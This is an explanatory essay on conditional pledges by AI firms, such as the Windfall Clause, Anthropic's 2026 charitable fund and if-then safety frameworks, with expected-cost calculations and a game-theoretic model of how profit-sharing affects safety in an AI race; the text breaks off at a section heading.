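# Conditional pledges in AI governance: why firms might accept obligations that bind only if they succeed

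## What a conditional pledge is and which ones AI companies have made

A conditional pledge is a promise that creates a duty only if a stated event happens. AI companies have made several, some about money and some about safety. One of the most recent concerns a charitable fund that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced on 18 October 2026. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares to the fund straight away as an ordinary gift, if stockholders approved. The conditional part is that its board could add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rose above a set baseline. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put the next trigger near $124.50 a share, relying on a press report that the baseline was $83, the price at which Anthropic sold stock to the public in November.

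A pledge like this has a promisor, who makes it; a trigger, the event that brings the duty into force; the duty itself; a beneficiary; and an enforcer, who can insist on performance. Anthropic is the promisor, and the trigger is a share price that anyone can look up. The duty is closer to a permission, because the extra 2% comes "at the board's discretion" and directors who add nothing will have broken no promise. The beneficiaries are undecided, since Anthropic has mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations" without choosing between them. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so it is unlikely to enforce the pledge by suing for the shares.

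Interest in such pledges comes from worries that a handful of AI firms could earn a larger share of the world's income than any firm has before, or that they could build systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. Nobody knows whether either will happen. Conditional pledges are attractive because a firm may accept a duty that depends on an uncertain event, even if it would refuse the same duty today. But a firm that pledges readily because the event seems remote may also abandon the pledge readily if the event happens.

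### What brings the duty into force

Many of the pledges about money bind only if the company succeeds commercially. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), developed at the University of Oxford, sets out the fullest design, a binding promise by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted a similar pledge in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their stake, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit held equity worth about $130 billion and had a right to more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026).

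Commercial triggers can also shift control of a company. Anthropic's charter gives a group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, then a majority of three, as time passes or the company meets fundraising milestones.

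The safety pledges take effect when a developer succeeds technically. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the general form, known in the field as an if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have matching safeguards working, and will delay deployment or development until it does. In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could coach a malicious actor, step by step, to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy or keep the model.

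Three companies had published detailed frameworks along these lines by the time Karnofsky wrote. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter security and misuse protections to a series of "AI safety levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk and ruled out deploying any model that scored above "medium" after mitigation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named "critical capability levels" at which a model might pose severe risks, and listed possible safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists frameworks from other companies, including Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere.

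Companies also made a joint pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories. Each promises to set thresholds of intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below them.

Profit pledges and capability pledges differ in two ways that affect whether a firm will keep them. First, capability is much harder to establish than profit, which accountants already measure and outsiders can check. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle Karnofsky's example, which is to give novices an AI adviser and see whether they can build and release a weapon. Testers therefore rely on easier substitutes, and a model that fails a test may succeed when someone prompts it differently. Second, a profit pledge falls due after the money has come in, while a capability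 pledge falls due when the firm has a valuable new product it hasn't yet sold.

Some pledges depend on what other people do. Matching grants are a familiar example. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. Similarly, an assurance contract binds each party only if enough others also sign, and some crowdfunding campaigns take no money until they reach their target.

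In the companies' safety frameworks, conditions that depend on what others do have mostly loosened obligations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these documents, cites Meta's threshold, which applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. It also cites a provision under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors had no equivalent ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued for flexibility because a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to rivals that take fewer precautions. The objection is that every company's standard becomes part of the baseline for the others, so one relaxation can justify the next. An assurance contract has the opposite effect, since each signature gives others a reason to sign.

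### Binding promises and public statements

The size of a pledge is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings in the company, a stake that the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes reported that Anthropic, in its filing for the share sale, described these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The timing, amounts and recipients are undecided.

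The company's own fund is further along. Two days after the announcement, the accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf said the move "reflects more of an intention to do things in the ..." than an act (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). By November Anthropic had acted, transferring 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, to a limited liability company it controls. A private foundation in the United States must distribute at least 5% of its endowment, but a limited liability company has no such obligation, and Anthropic has published no timetable for giving the money out.

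Personal pledges to charity can also be binding or nonbinding. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a nonbinding commitment by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, with the Founders Pledge, which binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of what they earn when they sell their shares. A company can bind itself through a contract with an outside party, as the Windfall Clause would, or by writing the promise into its corporate charter, as Anthropic did for its trustees.

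The safety frameworks are mostly company policies that no outside party can enforce. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares AI governance arrangements, including the Seoul commitments and the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It reports that no external mechanism takes over if a laboratory's internal safety governance fails or key staff leave.

The wording of a pledge matters as much as its legal form. Most of the frameworks in the 2025 review hedge their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in such documents, counts a sentence as a commitment whether its verb is "must" or "could", and records the trigger separately from the action it obliges the company to take. This separation is sensible because a framework can have a trigger with no fixed duty attached. In 2024,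 for example, Google DeepMind's framework named the dangerous capability levels but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each would require.

### From the common good principle to the Windfall Clause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the idea of a windfall pledge in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence. He proposed a moral norm, the "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with widely held moral ideals. A firm could meet the requirement to share the benefits by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would receive profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, for which Bostrom suggested a trillion dollars a year, and any profits above it would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral criterion. States could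 make a similar promise about any share of world output above, say, 90%.

Bostrom thought such a clause would be "substantially costless" to adopt, since any given firm was extremely unlikely to pass the ceiling and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote chances. Humanity would still gain a valuable guarantee, "insofar as the commitments could be trusted". The norm could begin as a voluntary moral commitment and later be written into law and treaties.

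For some years nobody took the proposal further. Cullen O'Keefe, the 2020 report's lead author, explained why in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). Researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford liked the idea but did not know whether company directors, who owe duties to shareholders, could lawfully give away profits on that scale. O'Keefe took up the question as an intern in summer 2018, concluded that directors could, and then wrote the report with five colleagues.

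The report changed Bostrom's sketch in three ways. First, it made the trigger relative, defining a windfall as profits of roughly 1% or more of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. Bostrom's trillion dollars was a little over 1% of GWP in 2014, but the relative threshold would rise if AI made the whole economy much larger. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached it. Second, the firm would owe a rising share of its profits, on a schedule the report calls the Windfall Function, whereas Bostrom would have had it give away everything above the ceiling. Third, the report replaced the moral commitment with a contract between the firm and a "distributor", a separate body that receives the money for the common good and can go to court to enforce the promise. The clause therefore has all five parts of a pledge on paper. O'Keefe and colleagues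 wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt it, all things considered.

### Why a remote promise is cheap, and what that does to it

Bostrom's remark that the clause would cost almost nothing refers to its expected cost, which is the cost if the trigger is met multiplied by the probability that it is met. If a law student promises their old school $50,000 on becoming a partner in a law firm, and has a 10% chance of becoming one, the expected cost is 0.10 × $50,000, or $5,000. If several outcomes would each cost a different amount, the expected cost is the sum of each amount multiplied by its probability.

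Discounting lowers the figure again. Money due later costs less than money due now, because a smaller sum can earn a return in the meantime, as it does in a savings account. With a return of *r* a year, a payment of *C* that falls due in *t* years with probability *p* has a present expected cost of

*p* × *C* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

If the partnership would come in twenty years and savings earn 5%, the student's promise costs about $1,900 today.

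That is the *ex ante* view, from before anyone knows whether the trigger will be met. The pledge can look different *ex post*, once the trigger has been met. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the difference with the stock options that Facebook granted to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. When Zuckerberg exercised them in 2012 and 2013, they were worth over $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were probably a reasonable grant when Facebook made it.

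The same gap produces time inconsistency, in which a plan that was best for its maker at the outset is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, as when someone sets an alarm at night and switches it off in the morning. The new law partner now certainly owes $50,000, due at once, and has already had twenty years of the school's gratitude. A firm would be in a similar position. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that one advantage of signing is that goodwill from staff and the public would start to arrive that day, long before any payment. But the firm would already have had those benefits when the payment came due, and fresh goodwill may be a small inducement beside a payment of that size. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall will be less willing to sign, so firms have to make the promise while success still looks remote.

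They also argue that signing would send "a convincing, costly signal" that the firm means to develop AI ethically. A costly signal is an act that reveals something about a firm because firms of another kind would not find it worth the cost. A used-car dealer's two-year warranty is both a costly signal and a conditional pledge. A dealer with sound cars will seldom have to pay out, but a dealer with bad ones would pay constantly, so a buyer can learn something about the cars from the offer.

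The Windfall Clause fits this pattern less well. Signing it costs least for the firms least likely to earn a windfall, and the clause is designed to keep the cost low for every firm. If a court can enforce the promise, a firm that doesn't care about the cause bears the full expected cost of signing, while a firm that would have given the money away regardless bears almost none. Signing is informative because of that difference, which can be no larger than the expected cost. If nobody can enforce the promise, the indifferent firm can also sign at no cost.

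## What a promise costs when it may never fall due

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing the Windfall Clause would have an expected cost of about $649 million for a hypothetical AI firm, an amount a large technology company could afford. The same promise would cost a firm close to success hundreds of times as much. This difference affects which firms would sign and what outsiders can learn from a signature.

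### The Windfall Function

The Windfall Function works like an income tax. Each year a signatory compares its pre-tax profit with GWP, divides the profit into brackets, and owes a different percentage of each. The right-hand column below follows from the rates O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate owed on profit within the bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
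|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1%–1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1%–10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10%–100% | 50% | 46.8% |

A firm whose profit equals 2% of GWP owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profit above 1%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profit. Because each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, a firm always keeps more by earning more and has no strong reason to hold its profit just below a threshold.

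The 1% bracket roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. It is there partly for legal reasons, since a firm that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. It also gives the distributor time to set up its procedures while little money is at stake. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything.

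O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as a proof of concept, but the duty applies to profit before tax, which would need to change. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a critique on a web forum for effective altruists, points out that governments might raise corporate taxes steeply after a windfall, so that tax and duty together exceeded 100%. In the top bracket, a 51% tax with no deduction for the donation would make the firm lose money on each extra dollar of profit. Defining profit as income after tax would solve the problem. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggested another solution, letting an appropriate tax replace the duty.

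### The cost to one imaginary firm

In the worked example, a signatory makes $5 trillion in profit from AI in 2060, when the OECD forecasts gross world product will be $268 trillion. All sums are in 2010 dollars. The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total for the year is $488.12 billion, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

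To find what this promise would have cost in 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues gave the firm a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, which they considered optimistic. They also assumed that a successful firm would owe the same amount every year for ever. Finally, they discounted at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors in internet software firms require. They applied the discount by multiplying each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, starting with the 41 years from 2019 to 2060:

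488.12 × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + …) = 488.12 × 0.9^41 / 0.1 ≈ $64.93 billion

A 1% chance of owing that much has an expected cost of $649 million.

Multiplying by 0.9 is not quite the same as discounting at 10%. A dollar invested at 10% becomes $1.10 after a year, so a dollar due next year costs 1/1.1 today, or about 91 cents. The extra cent hardly matters over one year, but it compounds over 41. The standard method gives

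488.12 × (1/1.1^41 + 1/1.1^42 + …) = 488.12 × 11 / 1.1^41 ≈ $107.9 billion

and an expected cost of about $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than the published figure.

The correction does little harm to the paper's argument. The paper compared its cost estimate of $649 million with the cash donations of Gilead Sciences, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave about $414 million in 2010 dollars. The corrected cost of $1.08 billion is 2.6 times that sum, but it covers a promise that lasts for ever, while Gilead gave its $414 million in a single year. At a rate of 10%, the corrected cost is equivalent to $108 million a year, or about a quarter of what Gilead gave, so the promise is cheaper on an annual comparison than the paper made it look.

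The result is much more sensitive to the chance and the date. Take a firm with a 20% chance of the same profits, and suppose payments would begin in five years:

0.20 × 488.12 × 11 / 1.1^5 ≈ $667 billion

This is 618 times the cost in the first case. The better odds multiply the cost by 20, and the 36 fewer years of waiting multiply it by about 31. So a promise becomes much more expensive as its date approaches, even if the firm's prospects haven't improved. Lowering the discount rate from 10% to 5% would also raise the expected cost for the original firm, with its 1% chance, to nearly $14 billion.

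A sum in dollars also leaves out how much the firm hopes to earn. In both cases the promise takes 9.8% of the present value of the windfall, because probability and delay shrink the profit and the duty in the same proportion. For a large company with many products, a remote windfall may be a small part of what its shares are worth, and 9.8% of a small part is easy to give up. But if a start-up's investors are paying mainly for a slim chance of enormous profit, the clause would take nearly a tenth of what they are buying. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that windfall profits make up very little of a signatory's present value, but in a note they cite studies of venture capital as evidence against this, since venture investors typically make most of their money on a few extreme successes. They also accept that investors might prefer a rival that had not signed, which would hurt the signatory long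 before any windfall.

Their comparison with Mark Zuckerberg's stock options supports a narrower point. The grant covered 120 million shares at six cents each, their fair value then. An option can't be worth more than the share it buys, so the whole grant was worth at most $7.2 million when Facebook made it. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the legal treatment of a windfall promise should likewise depend on its expected cost on the day of signing.

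The comparison with stock options is less useful for judging whether a firm would want to sign. A company grants options to give an executive a reason to raise the share price, and that incentive helps produce the success that makes the options expensive. The charity or trust that would receive money under a Windfall Clause does nothing to bring about the windfall, so any benefit to the firm has to come from how other people react to the promise.

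### What a firm gains by signing

O'Keefe and colleagues expect signatories to gain public goodwill, an advantage in recruiting, and some protection against heavy taxation or expropriation. They put no dollar figure on any of these. They argue that because the gains come before the payments, a firm would benefit overall even if the two were equal before discounting.

O'Keefe and colleagues base their case for goodwill on research into corporate social responsibility, meaning what companies do for society beyond their legal duties. They cite reviews by the management scholar Marc Orlitzky and coauthors, who found that companies with better social records tended to have better financial results and lower risk. Part of that correlation may exist because profitable companies have more money to spend on good works. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" in which social and financial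 performance improve each other. They also cite the political scientist David Vogel, who argued in *The Market for Virtue* (2006) that responsibility pays only for some firms, namely those that have built their brand on it and those prominent enough for activists to target. The best-known AI developers probably belong in the second group.

The larger difficulty is that this research mostly covers companies that had already acted, whereas a signatory to the Windfall Clause has so far spent nothing. It gets credit only if people believe that it will pay, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "a challenging bar to meet".

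The evidence on recruitment is more specific. O'Keefe and colleagues, citing the economists Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang, report that firms with a strong reputation for responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. In the working paper for that study, Nyborg and Zhang (2011) combined Norwegian wage registers with data on firms' reputations from a company that advises employers on their image. The reputation data came from surveys in 2006 and 2007, according to The Journalist's Resource. After adjusting for many background variables, Nyborg and Zhang found that a responsible reputation was significantly associated with lower wages.

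O'Keefe and colleagues infer from an association that responsible firms "are able to pay much lower wages", which is a stronger claim than the association supports. Firms with good reputations may also offer security or interesting work, and people may accept less pay for those reasons. *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, a review of the field from IZA World of Labor, reports that socially responsible groups are more productive in laboratory experiments. They attract cooperative people, and early cooperation then encourages more. This gives some support to the idea that responsibility itself makes a difference, but the experiments provide little evidence about a promise that may never cost anything.

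By a rough calculation, signing would have to cut the pay of a firm's AI specialists by about 22% to cover an expected cost of $1.08 billion. This assumes that the firm employs a thousand specialists at $500,000 each. A source that O'Keefe and colleagues cite put pay at top technology firms at $300,000 to $500,000 in 2018, so this is the top of the range. The annual bill would be $500 million, which has a present value of $5 billion if it continues for ever and is discounted at 10%. The full Norwegian difference of 38% would be more than enough to cover the $1.08 billion. A saving of 10% would cover less than half of it, and no saving on pay could cover $667 billion.

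Protection from governments could be worth far more. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a firm with windfall profits would face political pressure if it had refused to sign. If a few shareholders had become immensely rich while many people had lost their jobs, voters might demand taxes or seizures that cost the firm more than the clause would. A signatory might escape some of this, and it would also get credit for generosity, which it would not get for paying tax.

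Much of the literature cited for this comes from mining and other extractive industries, where companies fund local projects to keep what the industry calls a "social licence to operate". A mining company needs the consent of the people around one site, so it's unclear how well the lesson applies to a company that sells software worldwide.

Their historical example also went badly. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government between $22 million and $109 million (in 2015 dollars) for social welfare. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe doubted that the effort had "turned out well for the company". The case offers some support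 for promising early, before there are profits to draw attention to, but it can't show that an early promise would have protected the company.

This motive also conflicts with the aims of the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues say that they do not intend it as a substitute for taxation, and that a private contract can't stop a state from taxing. But the clause protects a signatory from tax only if governments take less than they otherwise would have. To that extent, the money comes from the taxpayers of one country, and the firm's shareholders lose nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this possible public cost, but they might still favour the exchange because they expect global philanthropy to do more good per dollar than national budgets.

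Managers could have a personal reason to sign. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a chief executive can normally spend only a few percent of the profits freely, but under the clause might direct perhaps half of them to causes they favour. A commenter objected that the original design gives the money to an independent distributor. The author replied that no firm was known to have set up a binding trust to do this, and that managers would have wide discretion over who ran one. If this is right, the clause will appeal most to managers who are confident of success, regardless of its effect on their shareholders.

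### Which firms would sign

A firm that cares only about its shareholders will sign if

*p* × *C* < *G*

where *p* is its chance of a windfall, *C* is the present cost of the payments if the windfall were certain, and *G* is what it gains by signing. The worked example gives a *C* of about $108 billion. Nobody has measured *G*, so take $5 billion, which is generous: it equals the pay of the thousand specialists for ever. The firm will then sign only if it puts its chance of success below 5/108, or about 4.6%.

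The clause therefore tends to attract firms that expect to fail. Imagine five rivals, of which at most one can win, with chances of 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 20%. If they consider only self-interest, the first three sign and the other two refuse. The chance that some firm earns a windfall is 37%, but the chance that a signatory does is only 7%. A count of signatures would put participation at 60% of the industry, but the clause would cover only about a fifth of the total chance of a windfall.

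O'Keefe and colleagues noticed this effect while answering a different objection. The researcher Haydn Belfield had worried that a firm that signed would seem to be announcing that it expected to become a giant, and would attract ridicule or political scrutiny. They replied that willingness to sign "should be negatively correlated" with the chance of an imminent windfall, so a signature is evidence that the firm does not expect one. This is a good answer to Belfield, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that signing is a costly signal of ethical intentions. In a shorter conference version, O'Keefe and colleagues called signing only "a meaningful signal", which is easier to defend.

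Outsiders can explain a firm's decision to sign in at least two ways. The firm may care about sharing the benefits of AI, or it may think it will never have to pay. If outsiders know little about the firm's prospects, they can't tell from the signature which explanation is right. If everyone can see that the firm is far ahead, the second explanation becomes implausible, and outsiders can infer a good deal about the firm's intentions. The firm with a 20% chance and five years to wait would accept an expected cost of $667 billion for a gain of $5 billion. The clause can therefore be a convincing signal from a leading firm, because signing is expensive for it, but not from a struggling firm that can sign cheaply.

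Firms also know things about their own progress that outsiders don't. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a game-theoretic study of the proposal, set this case aside because any pledge would then also signal a firm's hidden capabilities. They analysed firms that sign either before anyone's capabilities are known or after everyone's are. Yet private knowledge is probably the most realistic case. A firm that suddenly refused to renew or extend a pledge might reveal that it had made a breakthrough. That risk would give it a reason to keep signing, and its rivals a reason to watch for a refusal.

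Fewer firms will be willing to sign as the first payment approaches. When payments are five years away, *C* rises to about $3.3 trillion, and with the same gain of $5 billion, only a firm that puts its chance below 0.15% will sign. A firm whose chance stays at 1% throughout would stop being willing roughly 25 years before the first payment, which gives a rough deadline for the early promises that O'Keefe and colleagues say are necessary. O'Keefe said in the 2019 talk that informal pitches to a few places had met "generally positive reactions". Many people then still thought a windfall was decades away, so those reactions are weak evidence about what the same places would sign later.

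All of this assumes that *G* is fixed, and some gains would grow with the chance of success. Protection from taxes is the most important, since a firm needs it only if it has something to tax. Suppose that signing would save a successful firm taxes with a present value of *T*. It then signs if

*p* × *C* < *G* + *p* × *T*, or *p* < *G* / (*C* − *T*)

If *T* is $54 billion, half the cost of the clause, the cut-off rises from 4.6% to 9.3%. If the saving equals the cost, every firm should sign, however confident it is. Bova and colleagues study another gain of this kind, the sharing of risk between rivals, and in their model whether a firm should join does not depend on how likely it thinks transformative AI is. The claim that the clause selects for failure therefore depends on the assumption that firms sign for their reputation, because a firm that seriously feared expropriation might sign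 because it expected to win.

Another option, suggested by O'Keefe and colleagues, is for firms with better prospects to promise less, to even out the expected cost. The firm with a 20% chance would accept a promise that would cost it up to $25 billion in present value if it succeeded, since 20% of $25 billion is the $5 billion it gains. The clause would then cover a likely winner, but for less than a quarter of the money. Someone would also have to estimate each firm's chances, and every firm would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

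### What a cheap promise is worth to everyone else

The arithmetic leads to an objection. If a self-interested firm never promises more than it gets back, the public seems to receive little of value, so the clause can't be both nearly free for firms and a large benefit to humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues give two replies.

*The Windfall Clause* argues first that the clause could benefit the public even if it is never triggered. It could strengthen the norm that AI should serve everyone and make people less anxious about a future in which they have lost their jobs. The evidence for the second effect is survey data showing that white-collar workers, graduates and other well-placed groups view AI more favourably. This makes it plausible that security reduces anxiety, but it does not show that a 1% chance of a payment in 2060 would make anyone feel secure. If the promise did reassure people,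 they might also press less hard for taxes or other protection, and they would be worse off if the firm later failed to pay.

In the other reply, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the public should not apply the shareholders' discount rate to goods such as preventing a permanent concentration of wealth and power, because such a concentration would be about as bad whether it began sooner or later. The 1% chance of receiving $488 billion a year from 2060 is worth $1.08 billion at a 10% discount rate, but about $111 billion, roughly a hundred times as much, at 2%.

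This reply is more convincing if the public is concerned about power than if it is concerned about money. If the public only wanted money, it could ask the firm for $1.08 billion today and invest it, which should cost shareholders no more than signing the promise does. At a 10% return, the fund would hold about $54 billion in 2060, equal to the promise's expected value at that date. The public does better from the promise only if it can't earn 10% on its own investments, or if a dollar would do more good after a windfall than it would otherwise.

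There is good reason to think the clause would do more good. O'Keefe and colleagues call it, in passing, a sort of "unemployability insurance", and this may be a better answer to the objection than either of their replies. Homeowners buy fire insurance, even though the average customer pays in more than they get back, because the money arrives when their house has burned down. A windfall promise would likewise pay out when one company earns nearly 2% of world output and many people may be unable to find work. A fund of $54 billion would equal about six weeks of the clause's payments in that world. The firm would also owe the money only when it was richer than any company has ever been and could most easily spare it.

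## How a shared pledge changes a race between firms

A firm may sign a pledge to share its profits because it wants its rivals to sign too. Companies racing to build the same powerful AI system each have a reason to neglect safety in order to finish first. A promise that the winner will give away part of the prize reduces the gap between winning and losing, so every firm can take more care. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the extra safety can benefit even the winning firm by more than the amount it pays.

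### A race in which caution costs speed

The model builds on one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first transformative AI. A team's *capability* is how fast it could build the system with no precautions. Each team chooses its own *safety*, the probability, from 0 to 1, that its system will not cause a disaster. Precautions take time, so a team's *score* is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's system causes a disaster, everyone loses everything.

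Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two firms that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could win with any safety below 0.3. Overtaking would then be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The follower would overtake, so the leader has to lower its own safety until the follower no longer wants to. With *s* for the leader's safety and *Δ* for the gap in capability, that happens when

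*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*

The limit here is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The leader wins but has a 75% chance of causing a disaster, so its payoff is 0.25 and the follower's is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

Enmity and a close contest both make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger, because teams that learn they are closely matched cut their safety almost to nothing. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 37.5% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and a 59% chance if both teams know both.

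### What happens when the winner must share

Bova and colleagues added two quantities. The *pledged share* is the part of the prize that the winner gives away. *Donation enmity* measures how bad the firms consider a donation compared with disaster, on the same scale from 0 to 1. If it is 0.2, every firm values a dollar given away at 80 cents, whichever firm gives it.

Suppose both firms in the example pledge half the prize, and donation enmity is 0.2. The pledge changes their payoffs through two factors:

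- The prize is worth less to the winner, by a factor of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The same factor multiplies the loser's payoff, so it doesn't affect how much safety either firm chooses.
- Enmity shrinks by a factor of (1 − 0.5) / 0.9, or about 0.56, because half of a rival's prize would now go to causes that the loser also values. Effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

The leader can now raise its safety to 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.45 before the follower wants to overtake. The leader's payoff is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, and the follower's is about 0.23. The winner gains even though it gives away half its prize, because it is 80% more likely to have a prize.

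| Pledged share | Leader's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A pledge of about 79% is the smallest that makes the race fully safe, and it is also the best one for the winner. A larger pledge costs the winner more money without making the race any safer.

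The Windfall Clause takes far less than this. Under the schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, the imaginary firm that earned $5 trillion would give away 9.8% of its profit. In this race, a pledge of that size raises safety from 0.25 to 0.27. A firm that earned all of world output would give away 46.8%, which would raise safety to 0.43. The model therefore supports a much larger pledge than the one proposed, but a firm that would sign the smaller pledge might refuse the larger one.

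The firm's decision doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to build transformative AI. If nobody builds it, nobody pays and the pledge has no effect. If somebody builds it with probability *p*, the leader compares *p* × 0.41 with *p* × 0.25, and the first is larger for any positive *p*. By contrast, a firm that signs for the sake of its reputation finds signing less attractive as success becomes more likely.

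This depends on Bova and colleagues' stated assumption that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A firm that might become enormously rich from a safe product would have to factor in donations that did not make it any safer. The act of signing must also impose no burden. If it took some management time or political capital, only firms that saw a reasonable chance of transformative AI would sign.

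### Why a firm far ahead would refuse

A firm's position in the race matters. Bova and colleagues distinguish an early pledge, which firms make before anyone knows who is ahead, from a late pledge, which they make once everyone knows.

An early pledge of the entire prize would make the race fully safe and give every firm a payoff of 1 minus its donation enmity. In the main example, there are two firms, enmity is 0.5, and capabilities range from 0 to 2. Without a pledge, a firm can expect an average payoff of about 0.58, so it should sign if its donation enmity is below 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the average payoff falls to about 0.33. Firms then have more to gain from ending the race, so they should sign at any donation enmity up to 0.67, even if they dislike the donations more than a rival's victory.

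Only the leader might refuse a late pledge, since any pledge that benefits the leader also benefits the other firms. If the leader would have a safety of *s* without a pledge, it will accept some pledge as long as its donation enmity is at most 1 / (1 + *s*). In the worked example, *s* is 0.25 and the cut-off is 0.8, so the leader signs readily. A leader with a safety of 0.9 has a cut-off of 0.53. With a donation enmity of 0.2, it would agree to give away at most half the prize, and would prefer to give 12%. A leader whose gap is at least as large as its enmity is already perfectly safe, so it has no reason to give away any of the prize.

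Bova and colleagues conclude that early pledges are credible because firms that learn their positions will "rarely" want to withdraw, but their formulas support this less strongly. The formulas show that leaders would often agree to *some* late pledge, whereas a leader who has signed early is committed to a particular one. In their analysis, the early pledge that guarantees full safety is 100% of the prize. With a donation enmity of 0.2, that pledge gives the leader a payoff of 0.8, so it would rather have no pledge whenever its safety would otherwise be above 0.8. This happens in 64% of races in their main example. In 56% of races, the leader is so far ahead that it would be perfectly safe without any pledge.

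If a leader comfortably ahead of its rivals withdrew from the pledge, the world would lose the promised donation but little or no safety. The race therefore gives a firm a reason to keep its promise while a rival is close behind, but very little reason once it has a comfortable lead.

### Getting every firm to sign

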